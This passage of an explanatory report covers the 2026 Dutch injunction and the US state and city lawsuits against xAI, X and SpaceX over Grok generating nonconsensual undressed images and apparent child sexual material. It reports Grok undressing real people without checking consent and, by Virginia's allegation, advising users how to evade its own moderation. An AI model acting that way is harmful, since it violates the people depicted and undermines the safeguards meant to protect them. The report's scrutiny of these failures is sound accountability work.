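Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop the undressing of real people without consent. It got no response at first, and then took them to court in Amsterdam. In the letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that the three versions named in it permitted NCII or CSAM. This claim was much stronger than X's January announcement because it covered what Grok could produce, not just the measures the companies had taken.

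The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits told the lawyers that its tests still succeeded, and the lawyers asked for details of the account, tool, requests and results so that the companies could investigate. Later that day, Offlimits used a photograph of a real man to generate a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he had consented. Offlimits sent examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing, and wrote that such material was easy to make with a free or paid account. It did not report how many times it had tried.

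The companies then repeated Offlimits' requests and told the judge that the chatbot inside X had refused them. This is evidence that the version inside X had improved, though it comes from the companies themselves. Offlimits' findings could also be accurate, because the judgment does not specify which version it used, and the companies may have fixed the fault after receiving the examples. The judge noted that the measures of 4 and 20 January apparently did not apply to the standalone app and said it was unclear why.

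The judge found the retest insufficient and saw two inconsistencies in the companies' position. They said that generating CSAM was impossible, but also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. And they made the claim of impossibility without testing requests that specified a child's age, which they left out because such requests are prohibited.

On 26 March the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing undressed images of people living in the Netherlands who had not expressly consented, and material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. It also prohibited X from offering Grok while the violations continued. Each of the three companies faced a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobeying, up to €10 million. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) calls the order the first binding injunction by a European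 court against an AI image generator over such content. The companies had ten working days after receiving the judgment to confirm in writing how they had complied.

Accounts of this test contain two date errors. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes a courtroom demonstration on 9 March, but the hearing was on 12 March. The judgment says in one passage that the companies wrote their denial on the day of the test, and Jahangir repeats this. But the judgment also quotes the denial from the letter of 6 March, which the companies referred back to on 9 March. The earlier date helps the companies only slightly, because they maintained the denial at the hearing, after Offlimits had sent its examples.

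Of all the companies' statements, this denial seems the most likely to be false. It was absolute, so one successful attempt in any of the three named versions would disprove it. But the court did not find that anyone had lied. It was deciding a request for urgent measures, which required only reasonable doubt about the safeguards. The lawyers had also addressed the denial to a Dutch foundation, so American consumers could not have relied on it in January.

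### "Zero tolerance" and images of children

The companies also said they had a "zero tolerance" policy for any form of child sexual exploitation, according to The Record's summary of the lawsuits. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" because its operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state, Delouya and Gold reported.

X's zero-tolerance policy is better judged by what X did once someone had found a prohibited image than by whether any appeared at all. The Record reports that almost 30% of the sexualized images of children that CCDH identified were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them, and that many remained reachable through separate web addresses after X had removed them. CCDH's sample contained 101 such images, so 30% would be about 30. X had evidently taken down most of them, but leaving nearly a third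 online for a week is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "zero tolerance".

xAI says it strengthened Grok's filters on or around 4 January to reject requests for sexualized content involving minors. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding material made with Grok Imagine that showed people it suspected were minors. It reported this material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of illegal content. Researchers can't confirm such suspicions, because they can't verify the age of a person who may not exist. The Dutch judge had the same difficulty with pictures that Offlimits made on 9 March, which it said showed a girl of about 14. The judge called one of them clearly sexualized but left open whether it was illegal, because the person was fictional and not certainly a minor. These findings are decent evidence that the filters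 were imperfect, but weaker evidence that xAI had none.

Musk's promise is easier to check, because one illegal picture would contradict it. The Amsterdam court concluded provisionally that the video of the man undressing broke European data protection law, so Grok seems to have produced at least one video that was illegal in the country where somebody asked for it. Most readers would probably have taken "will refuse" as a guarantee, though Musk could answer that an "operating principle" only describes how the company wants Grok to behave.

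### What Virginia's investigators found

Investigators in the Virginia attorney general's office ran their own tests and found Grok's image moderation inconsistent, according to the state's complaint as reported by Jones (2026) in *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Child Sexual Abuse Images*. They also found that Grok would advise users on how to get around the moderation. Neither Jones nor The Record gives the dates of the tests, the number of attempts or the version of Grok.

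"Inconsistent" implies that the moderation sometimes worked, so this finding alone suggests an unreliable safeguard more than an invented one. The allegation that Grok advised users on avoiding the filter is more damaging. A company can reasonably say that it is trying to keep up with determined rule-breakers, but that is much harder to say if its own product is helping them. According to Rankin, Virginia also alleges that users openly traded ways of getting past Grok's limits and that the companies did not act promptly to stop it.

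The dates of the investigators' tests could matter a great deal. Ten months after X's first restrictions, the lawsuits allege that Grok can still produce nonconsensual sexual images, while X's safety team said on 23 November that it had taken action to block such prompts. A test from mid-January would only confirm what Reuters and the Guardian had already published. If the investigators got the same results in the autumn, on the website or in the chatbot inside X, Virginia would have direct evidence against the claim that worldwide safeguards had been in place there since January. The number of attempts also matters, because "inconsistent" could describe a filter that fails once in a hundred tries or one that fails two times in three.

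## How did a joint letter lead to two lawsuits?

The joint letter of 23 January 2026 carried no penalty, and ten months passed before any of the attorneys general who signed it sued. States usually investigate companies confidentially, so most of what happened in between is not public. Many of the known dates come from other people's lawsuits and from SpaceX's reports to its investors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
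| --- | --- |
| 14 or 15 January | Ashley St. Clair sues xAI in New York |
| 23 January | 35 attorneys general send xAI the joint letter |
| 24 March | Baltimore sues xAI, X and SpaceX |
| April | News breaks that SpaceX has warned investors about inquiries into Grok's images |
| 19 May | Platforms' removal duty under the Take It Down Act takes effect |
| 4 August | SpaceX publishes its first quarterly report |
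| October | SpaceX tells investors that Virginia is weighing legal action |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon announce their lawsuits |

### Investigations in other states

California and Arizona both announced investigations in January. Neither had sued by 23 November, and neither appears to have announced a settlement or closed its case.

There are probably other investigations. Jones reported in November that several attorneys general had announced investigations of Grok "in recent months", and Thompson (2026), in *Musk's SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick Images*, wrote that more states were investigating. Jones could mean that new investigations began in the summer or autumn, or could be referring loosely to January. The Record's story on the two lawsuits mentions only California's investigation.

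Virginia and Oregon, the two states that sued, did not lead the January letter, and none of the four states that led it had sued by 23 November. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, took office on 17 January, six days before the letter went out. The lawsuits therefore look more like a separate project by two of the group's members than the group's planned next step.

### The private lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York about a week before the joint letter. According to Delouya and Gold, she alleges that Grok kept producing sexual images of her after she publicly told it that she did not consent. She also alleges that X users found photographs of her at 14, fully clothed, and had Grok alter them to undress her. She asked for a jury trial and compensation for emotional distress and loss of privacy.

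xAI sued St. Clair in Texas for $75,000. It argued that she had accepted its terms of service, which require users to bring disputes in the courts of Tarrant County, Texas. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said she had never heard of a defendant suing somebody "for notifying them of their intention to use the legal system".

Delouya and Gold date St. Clair's suit to Wednesday 14 January and xAI's to the next day, but Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) dates hers to Thursday 15 January. Goldberg's remark fits the later date slightly better, because it implies xAI was reacting to a warning that St. Clair would sue.

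The Texas suit points to a practical advantage states have over victims. Many of the people Grok undressed in images have X accounts, so xAI can argue that they agreed to sue only in Texas. An attorney general enforcing state law has made no such agreement, so xAI probably can't use its terms of service to move a state's case to Texas.

There is also a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group. The plaintiffs say that people used the company's tools to turn their childhood photographs into abuse material, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike the researchers who studied Grok's output, the plaintiffs can prove the children's ages if they can identify the original photographs.

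### Baltimore sued before any state

Baltimore sued X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX in the Circuit Court for Baltimore City on 24 March, eight months before the states sued, according to *City of Baltimore Sues Over Grok AI's Role in Generating Non-Consensual Sexualized* (2026), an announcement by the city's law firm, DiCello Levitt. The city sued under its own Consumer Protection Ordinance.

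Baltimore's lawsuit is the earliest identifiable suit by a local government, but a smaller place may have sued earlier. *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the city's lawyers called it the largest city to sue, and *Baltimore Takes XAI To Court Over Grok's Sexual Deepfakes* (Berg, 2026) describes it as "one of the first municipalities" to do so.

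The city's argument resembles the one Virginia and Oregon later made. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Baltimore Banner, residents could reasonably expect not to come across illegal content on X, and could expect X not to harass its own customers with deepfakes. Nobody has shown that the two states took the idea from Baltimore, and they didn't need to, because attorneys general regularly use consumer protection law against technology companies.

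A state is also better placed to bring this kind of case. Ben Yelin, a program director at the University of Maryland's Center for Cyber Health and Hazard Strategies, told Technical.ly that cities often have more success using state consumer protection law than relying on local law alone. Maryland's attorney general signed the January letter but has not sued.

### What the Take It Down Act changed

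The attorneys general had asked xAI in January to start honoring removal requests before federal law required it. That law, the Take It Down Act of 19 May 2025, immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes, but gave platforms a year to set up a removal process.

Since 19 May 2026, a person shown in such an image, or someone acting for them, has been able to send the platform a written request to remove it. The request must identify the image and state in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

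The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties from platforms that ignore it. State attorneys general cannot enforce the act. A state unhappy with how X handled requests would have to complain to the FTC or bring a claim under its own law. When Baltimore sued in March, the federal government had taken no action against xAI, according to Engadget's *Baltimore sues xAI over Grok deepfakes*.

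Even perfect compliance with the act would have met only part of what the states asked for in January:

- The act covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini falls outside it.
- The removal duty applies mainly to services that host material from their users. X clearly qualifies, but it is doubtful that Grok's private app and website do.
- Nothing in the removal duty stops a company from generating the images in the first place.

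Whether the 48-hour deadline applies also depends on who makes the request. Some of the sexualized images of children that CCDH found stayed on X for far longer than 48 hours after someone flagged them, but a research group's report does not trigger the deadline unless the group is acting for the person pictured. Other federal laws, already in force in January, apply to such images if they meet the legal definition of CSAM.

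So the act may have weakened one of the states' complaints, that X was ignoring victims, but not the main one. Virginia and Oregon still had to use their own laws if they wanted a court to consider what Grok could produce and what the companies had said about it.

### What SpaceX told its investors

X and xAI were private companies in January and had little obligation to tell the public about legal threats. SpaceX acquired xAI in February and, as it prepared to sell shares on the stock market, had to describe the risks to possible buyers.

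In April, Reuters reported on SpaceX's regulatory filing ahead of the share sale. In it, SpaceX warned that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could lead to lawsuits, liability and government action, "including loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", as quoted in The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). As its example, SpaceX cited an inquiry that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had opened in February.

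SpaceX also warned that spicy mode presented "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to a passage reproduced by MLex, a news service that covers regulation. The company added that offering such features could make enforcement actions and lawsuits more likely.

Companies list almost every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from angry shareholders, so the warning is not an admission that anything unlawful happened. The warning is still awkward for SpaceX, because the company told investors plainly about the danger while the states say consumers heard that the product was safe. The states would need older documents to show what xAI knew in December and January, when most of the counted images appeared.

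On 4 August SpaceX published its first quarterly report as a public company. Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that the quarterly report covered litigation over Grok's sexualized deepfakes, alongside disputes about privacy and patents. SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs of all kinds, so we can't tell from that figure how much it expected to lose over Grok. The reserve is less than 1% of the approximately $51.3 billion in cash that SpaceX held at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the following quarter.

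Stanciuc reports that SpaceX told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was weighing legal action, and concludes that the suit did not surprise the company. The filing was probably the same Form 10-Q, which has a section on legal proceedings and gives the company's share count as of 15 October.

Stanciuc paraphrases the warning, so "weighing legal action" could describe a letter threatening a lawsuit, a proposal to settle or a conversation between lawyers. Federal securities rules require public companies to disclose important legal proceedings that they know a government is contemplating. It is therefore reasonable to assume that SpaceX learned of Virginia's intentions from Virginia itself, but the disclosure does not show how.

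### Was the October warning a formal notice?

Both states' laws normally require an attorney general to warn a company in writing before suing it. The company can then offer an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a written promise to stop a practice. The state may accept this promise instead of suing.

Under section 59.1-203 of the Virginia Code, the attorney general must give a company written notice that the state is considering legal proceedings. The company must then get a reasonable chance to show that it did not break the law or to sign an assurance. The attorney general can skip the notice if they reasonably determine that irreparable harm will occur without immediate action, or if the company is about to leave the state or hide its property.

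Before suing, Oregon must tell the company what it allegedly did and what the state will ask a court to order, under ORS 646.632. The company then has 10 days to deliver an assurance. Oregon can sue at once if it has reason to believe that the delay would cause immediate harm to public health, safety or welfare.

The October warning could well refer to a notice of this kind. Virginia's statute and the federal disclosure rule both concern proceedings that a government is contemplating, so SpaceX would have had to consider disclosing a formal notice from Virginia. The timing also fits, since the lawsuit came about five weeks after 15 October, a plausible length for a "reasonable opportunity".

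But nothing public confirms it. Virginia could have raised the possibility of a lawsuit informally in October and sent the formal notice later, or sent the notice months earlier and kept talking. It could also have relied on the exception for irreparable harm, though that would be harder to justify ten months after signing a letter about the same product. Virginia probably did send a notice at some point, but it is unclear whether SpaceX was describing that notice in October.

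Stanciuc mentions only Virginia in connection with the filing, but Oregon may also have given warning. With a 10-day notice period, Oregon could have sent its notice as late as the second week of November, after SpaceX had finished its quarterly report.

If both states followed the usual procedure, SpaceX had a chance to avoid the lawsuits by promising changes. The states evidently did not get a promise they would accept. It isn't known whether SpaceX offered any, and it might have seen little reason to if it believed its safeguards already worked.

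### How the two states worked together

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, filed his suit "in collaboration with" Jones, according to Duncan. They sued separately because each was enforcing his own state's consumer protection law in that state's courts. Rayfield filed his in Multnomah County Circuit Court, in Portland (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

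The states announced both suits on Monday 23 November. Oregon may have submitted its complaint to the court electronically the day before, because the file name of the copy on the state's website gives 22 November as the submission date.

Stanciuc reports that both states also hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Platkin had brought a similar claim in April 2025, when as attorney general he sued the chat service Discord, alleging that it had misled parents and children about its safety features.

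Outside lawyers can make a large case affordable for a state, depending on how it pays them. Baltimore's firm works on contingency, according to The Baltimore Banner, so it earns nothing unless the city wins money. If Platkin's firm has a similar arrangement, Virginia and Oregon took on less financial risk by suing. But it would also give the lawyers a reason to care more about money than about changes to Grok, so the attorneys general would need to keep control of any settlement.

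Cooperating also lets the states divide the work of examining evidence, and it makes SpaceX defend the same conduct under two laws at once. A loss in Oregon would not bind a Virginia court either, although SpaceX would certainly quote the ruling there.

### Why have only two states sued?

No other attorney general appears to have explained publicly why their state has not sued. Virginia and Oregon did give reasons for suing. Jones said the companies had falsely told consumers "time and again" that they were protected. Duncan presents Oregon's case as part of Rayfield's Keeping Kids Safe Initiative, and Rayfield compared xAI to "the other technology companies that we're holding accountable". He had sued OpenAI six days earlier.

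Rayfield's remark fits an earlier prediction. In *US state enforcement actions over Grok sexual deepfakes a warning to all*, Miller (2026) argued on 3 February that the states' actions over Grok were a warning to every company that makes generative AI. Oregon, at least, seems to have treated Grok as one case in a larger campaign. That explains why Oregon was willing to sue, but not why other states held back.

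Party politics may explain who sued. The January letter was bipartisan, but Silverman notes that Jones and Rayfield are both Democrats. A Republican attorney general might hesitate to sue Musk, who has been a prominent ally of President Trump.

The party breakdown of the signatories gives this theory little support, though. Counting appointed attorneys general with the party that appointed them, Democrats held the office in 21 of the 31 states that signed the letter. Two states picked at random from those 31 would both have Democratic attorneys general about 45% of the time. Nineteen of the 21 Democrats have not sued, including those of New York and Illinois, which have large legal staffs. Party may explain why no Republican has sued, but something else must be holding back most of the signatories.

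Republicans have also been willing to sue AI companies over harm to children. Kentucky, whose Republican attorney general signed the letter about Grok, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January, Technical.ly reports. The state alleged that the company's chatbot was dangerous for children and violated consumer and data protection law. If Republicans are reluctant to sue over Grok, Musk is a more likely reason than any objection to the legal theory.

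Other states may simply still be gathering evidence. Virginia's investigators tested Grok themselves, and a state that relied only on press reports from January would have a weaker case about what the product does now. California may need longer than most because it probably has to obtain internal documents first to prove recklessness under its new deepfake law.

Some attorneys general may also have decided that xAI had done enough, because Grok's public account had improved. An office with limited staff could reasonably have moved on to other companies, especially once the FTC became responsible for removals in May. This explanation is most plausible for states worried mainly about public posts.

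The hiring of Platkin's firm may be the best clue to why these two states in particular acted together. A firm with a prepared legal theory could offer it to several attorneys general, and two may have accepted. It is equally possible that Jones and Rayfield agreed to sue first, then looked for a firm. Knowing which happened first would help settle the question, but that isn't public.

Other states also have a good reason to wait. SpaceX will probably ask the judges in Virginia and Oregon to dismiss the cases, and their rulings will show whether a consumer protection claim over AI-generated images can survive. A state that waits can learn from those rulings and still sue later if the time limit in its own law has not run out.

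## What do Virginia and Oregon allege?

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, filed his complaint in the Circuit Court for the City of Richmond on 23 November 2026, and Oregon's Dan Rayfield filed his in Multnomah County the same day. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that they sued the same four companies: Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), X Corp., and two that used to have xAI in their names, SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The City of Baltimore had sued the same four in March under their earlier names. SpaceX bought xAI only in February, after most of the counted images had appeared, so the states will probably have to show why SpaceX should be liable for what its subsidiaries did before it owned them.

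Both attorneys general make much the same allegations. They allege that xAI was behind its rivals and decided to compete by allowing sexual content. They also allege that it left out safeguards that other developers used, marketed Grok as a chatbot with fewer limits, put it inside X, charged for its image tools and told the public that protections were in place. Some of these allegations rest on the companies' own documents, while others are mostly inferred from the companies' behavior.

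### The alleged motive

Virginia alleges that the companies removed safeguards to push a "lagging product" to "tens of millions of new users", according to Rankin. Silverman reports that Oregon cites SpaceX filings, which show that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in the year to 31 March 2026 and that about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features. So even after the January surge, roughly four in five people on the combined platforms weren't using Grok. That gave xAI an obvious reason to promote Grok to X's users, but it doesn't show that anyone chose sexual content to attract them.

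According to The Record, Virginia claims that Musk led a decision to build a strategy on sexual content while the rest of the industry was growing worried about abuse. Jones wrote that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits".

Reporters disagree about what the opportunity was. The Record describes a strategy based on sexual content in general. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the opportunity as nonconsensual explicit deepfakes, including deepfakes of minors. A company can generally legally sell pornography of imaginary adults. To support Dupré's account, the states would need evidence that executives expected the images to also show real people and children, or didn't care whether they did.

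There is little public evidence of a decision by Musk. Harrison Dupré notes that Musk first responded to the images of undressed people by laughing, and that he praised X's growth in users while the images were spreading. This suggests he was pleased with the results, at least early on, but he could have welcomed a surge he hadn't planned.

Emails, meeting notes or testimony from staff would be far better evidence. Devin Kim, a former worker, has already sued the companies, alleging wrongful termination and retaliation under California's whistleblower law (*Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026). There is no public sign that Virginia or Oregon relies on Kim's case, but the states could look for witnesses among former staff.

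### The missing safeguards

Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that people could not use them to make any sexualized images, Rankin reports. "Defendants declined to implement these safeguards," Jones wrote. Blocking all such images is a blunt approach, because it also stops pictures of imaginary adults and consenting people, but it spares the developer from having to work out who has consented.

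Oregon's version is more specific. According to Silverman, Rayfield alleges that Grok lacked several protections that are standard in the industry:

- Adequate red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make a product misbehave so that the developer can fix it.
- Adequate filters on users' requests and on the finished images.
- Evaluations by independent outsiders.
- Effective monitoring of the methods that users found for getting around restrictions.

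One filter rejects a request before Grok makes anything, and the other checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch images from requests whose wording looked harmless. Open Class Actions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI* describes a private lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that any one of the standard safeguards would have prevented the deepfakes. That claim is too strong, since every filter misses something. SpaceXSI says it now screens every request and output.

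The Reuters comparison with rival chatbots supports the claim that xAI fell short of a common standard, but such a test can't show which safeguard was missing. Outsiders can see a picture that a filter should have caught, but not whether xAI tested the tool before release or what the testers told their managers, so Oregon will need the company's records to prove that part of its list.

Virginia claims both that xAI "stripped out" safeguards and that it "declined to implement" them. The first claim implies that Grok once had the safeguards, while the second suggests it may never have had them. The first would be worse for the company, because someone would have had to decide to remove safeguards that worked.

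Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), a letter of 5 January, gives some support to the first claim. The federation had led a coalition of fifteen groups that asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine on 15 August 2025, quoting an xAI employee who said the feature could "do nudity". It wrote in January that Grok Imagine had been part of a standalone app in August, and that the app made it somewhat harder to use real photographs. If the version on X made this easier, xAI did remove at least one safeguard. The August request also came four months before the surge, so it could help show that xAI had been warned, if somebody at the company knew about it.

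In public, Rayfield accused xAI of lying about "non-existent safety measures", but his complaint, as Silverman summarizes it, says only that several of the measures were inadequate or ineffective. The complaint's claim is easier to defend, because Virginia's investigators found that moderation sometimes worked.

### "Spicy" marketing

The states quote xAI's advertising to argue that weak limits were deliberate. According to Rankin, xAI promoted Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most rival chatbots refused. Virginia also cites the companies' promotion of Grok's "rebellious streak". The Record presents this phrase as a sign that executives knew full well that people could use Grok to make CSAM and NCII.

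That inference is weak, because a rebellious chatbot might swear or tell rude jokes, and answering a spicy question isn't the same as undressing someone in a photograph. The slogans do show that xAI treated having fewer limits than its rivals as a selling point. This makes it harder for the company to argue that it wanted the same protections as everyone else and was merely slow to build them.

Spicy mode is more direct evidence because its purpose was sexual content, but accounts of what it did differ. The lawsuits allege that it let users turn an existing photograph of a person into a sexual or nude image or video, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). Silverman writes that it turned AI-generated images into sexualized video clips.

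If the mode accepted ordinary photographs, xAI was promoting it even though undressing real people was one of its foreseeable uses, whereas a mode that worked only on AI-generated pictures could have been meant for undressing people who don't exist. The mode may have accepted both, and its design documents should show which images it accepted.

In a post of 14 January, which Popular AI reproduces, Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" for users who had switched on adult content. He compared this to what people can see in R-rated films. The post helps the states because Musk acknowledged that Grok was meant to produce nudity. It also helps the companies, which can argue that the nonconsensual images broke his rule because they showed real people.

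### The published instructions

xAI published Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before any user types a request. According to Virginia's complaint, as quoted by Rankin, the prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Jones adds that the prompt placed minimal restrictions on sexual content. Open Class Actions reports that the lawyers in the private case quote a line stating that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content".

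These instructions are probably the best evidence either state has about Grok's design. xAI wrote and published them, so it can hardly dispute their contents. They also cover the decision at the center of both cases, which is what Grok should do when it can't tell whether a request is harmful.

"Assume good intent" is sensible advice in many situations, such as when a parent asks which household chemicals are poisonous, but much less so when a stranger asks for a sexual picture of somebody else. The wording about age is literally true, since people often call adult women girls, but in a tool that makes sexual images it is dangerous because it favors treating someone who may be a child as an adult.

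The prompts don't prove everything the states need to show. A system prompt is one layer of control, and a separate filter can still block a picture the chatbot would otherwise make. Developers also revise their prompts, sometimes often. Virginia will have to show that the passages it quotes were in force when people made the images and governed the version of Grok they used.

### Spread through X

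Virginia alleges that X built Grok's editing tools into the social network in late 2025, according to Popular AI. The resulting "flood", as Jones calls it, was mainly images of women. The states cite CCDH's estimate of about 3 million sexualized images. Oregon also cites a rate of one sexualized image of an apparent child every 41 seconds, which comes from CCDH's estimate for children and has the same wide margin of error.

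Oregon also cites figures that don't come from CCDH. The nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, where US companies report suspected child exploitation. Silverman reports that xAI and X Corp. together submitted 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. Oregon links the rise to the launch of Grok Imagine on X.

The timing fits, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look because they cover every kind of suspected child exploitation on the companies' services, including material unrelated to Grok. A company that improves its detection will also file more reports, and xAI says it strengthened its filters for images of children in early January. Oregon would need a breakdown showing how many of the roughly 103,000 additional reports involved images Grok made.

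The quality of xAI's reports may hurt the company more. Citing data given to Congress, Oregon alleges that xAI submitted more than 135,000 reports beginning in 2025, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500, or under a tenth, because the others lacked necessary information. If true, this bears on how seriously xAI took its own statements about protecting children, though it doesn't prove that Grok made any particular image. The reports also suggest that xAI knew about suspected exploitation on its services before the public controversy, although "beginning in 2025" leaves the exact timing unclear.

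### Payment

Grok's messages to users are evidence of the paywall, but Virginia's claim that the companies profited from it is harder to prove. Many subscribers were already paying before January, and others may have joined for unrelated features. The states would need to know how many people subscribed after the change and what they then asked Grok to make.

### The allegedly false assurances

Jones says the companies' repeated assurances of protection were "false", according to Stanciuc. Virginia's complaint focuses on X's January statements about pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Oregon also cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and xAI's rules against exploiting children, according to Silverman. In its 14 January announcement, X also said it removed high-priority content, including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity.

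Both states allege that the assurances were false, citing tests in which Grok still made sexualized images afterward. Virginia's own tests are probably the most useful because investigators got their inconsistent results shortly before the state sued, according to Popular AI.

X's promise of 14 January came too late, though, to influence the woman in the private class action when she decided to post her photograph. According to Open Class Actions, she is from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed picture of herself on 2 January and found the next morning that Grok had altered it. The promise also came too late for nearly everyone in the images that CCDH counted, which Grok had posted by 8 January. For those weeks the states need older assurances, most obviously the two companies' standing policies on child exploitation, but those policies are mostly about children and most of the pictures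 showed women.

The states' deception claims could cover people who don't appear in the images. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented the safeguards meant to protect consumers "from exposure" to harmful sexual images, so someone who merely came across such images on X could count. In the joint announcement, Jones spoke of "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", according to Duncan. This may explain the claim, as The Record reported it, that Grok's output victimized millions. That figure could include everyone who relied on X's assurances while using it, whether or not Grok undressed them.

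### Design and deception

The allegations support the arguments that the companies released a product without adequate safeguards and that they misled the public about the safeguards it had. Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, report both arguments in Virginia's case, but only Oregon seems to have made the first, about the product's design, a separate legal claim.

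Virginia is suing under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act (VCPA). According to Popular AI's comparison of the complaints, the state alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and that they intentionally concealed risks. These claims concern what the companies told consumers or withheld from them, so the missing filters and permissive prompts matter in Virginia as evidence that the assurances were false and that the companies knew it.

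Under Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA), Rayfield also alleges that the companies gave misleading assurances and failed to disclose significant defects they knew about when people received the product. He adds that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself "unconscionable", which in ordinary legal usage means grossly unfair.

If X had promised nothing and had warned every user that strangers could use Grok to undress them in images, Virginia would have very little left to sue over under these claims. Oregon could still argue that releasing such a tool was unlawful, because a warning would not have protected the people in the photographs, many of whom had no dealings with Grok.

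The design argument is closer to what most people would find objectionable about Grok, but the deception argument is easier for a court to decide. A judge can compare a company's statement with what its product did without ruling on how safe an image generator must be. That probably explains why both states plead deception and only one added the broader design claim.

The two arguments are in some tension. To show that the design was deliberate, the states rely on things xAI did openly, such as advertising spicy mode and publishing its system prompts, but to show deception they have to say that the companies hid the danger. Both can be true, because advertising nudity is different from admitting that a product will undress real people, and few X users read system prompts. But the companies will surely argue that they didn't conceal a feature they were promoting.

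### The use of journalism

Rankin reports that both complaints draw heavily on news organizations' investigations. This is normal for a complaint, which only sets out what a state intends to prove, but it becomes a problem at trial. Courts generally treat a news article as hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, and they exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

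To prove that Grok made sexualized images of the Reuters reporters, for example, the states would need more evidence than the article itself. They could ask the reporters to testify, though news organizations often resist such requests. The company's logs of the same conversations would be better evidence, if they still exist. The logs could also show how Grok responded to all other users, including how often it refused, which no journalist has been able to measure.

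Even if a court won't accept the articles as proof of what Grok did, the states can use them to show when the companies learned of a problem. Reuters questioned xAI about its tests, for instance, so the company would struggle to claim that nobody had told it. For this purpose, the states don't have to prove that every detail in the article was right.

Other evidence doesn't depend on journalists. Courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it, which should cover X's announcements, the published system prompts and SpaceX's filings, and probably Musk's posts about Grok. Virginia's investigators can testify about their tests. CCDH's estimate would be easier to use than evidence that depends on journalists. It would be harder to use than the companies' statements or the investigators' testimony, because someone would have to explain the method in court and defend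 its broad definition of "sexualized". Overall, the states can more easily prove what the companies said than their motives for saying it.

### Differences between the complaints

The table compares the two cases as Popular AI and the news reports describe them.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged false statements | Which safeguards existed and how well the companies enforced them | Assurances about safety |
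| Alleged silence | Intentional concealment of risks | Failure to disclose known, significant defects |
| Claim about the product itself | None reported | Unconscionable to offer it without adequate safeguards |
| Notable evidence | Investigators' tests, system prompts, early marketing | CyberTipline reports, user figures, list of missing safeguards |

The differences in evidence may partly reflect what reporters chose to quote. The differences in the legal claims are more certain, because Popular AI worked from both complaints. These legal differences mean SpaceX could defeat the deception claims in both states and still face a trial in Oregon.

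Oregon puts more emphasis on children. Rayfield announced the suit under a headline about failing to "block child exploitation", and the CyberTipline figures and the zero-tolerance policy both concern children. Silverman reports that his complaint also refers to a policy brief on how to hold AI companies accountable when people use their tools to make abusive images, particularly of children.

Virginia gives more attention to women and to ordinary users of X, but Jones uses some of the strongest language about children. In the complaint, as quoted by Harrison Dupré, he alleges that the companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM". "Inundated" is hard to reconcile with CCDH's figures, in which fewer than one in a hundred sexualized images appeared to show a child, though that share still amounts to thousands of images. The companies obviously intended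 to release Grok, but the sentence leaves unclear whether Jones alleges that they also intended what people did with it.

In the January joint letter, which they signed with 33 others, both attorneys general wrote that Grok's ability to make these images "appeared" to be a feature and not a bug. They now allege this without qualification. Jones writes that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", and Rayfield says much the same.

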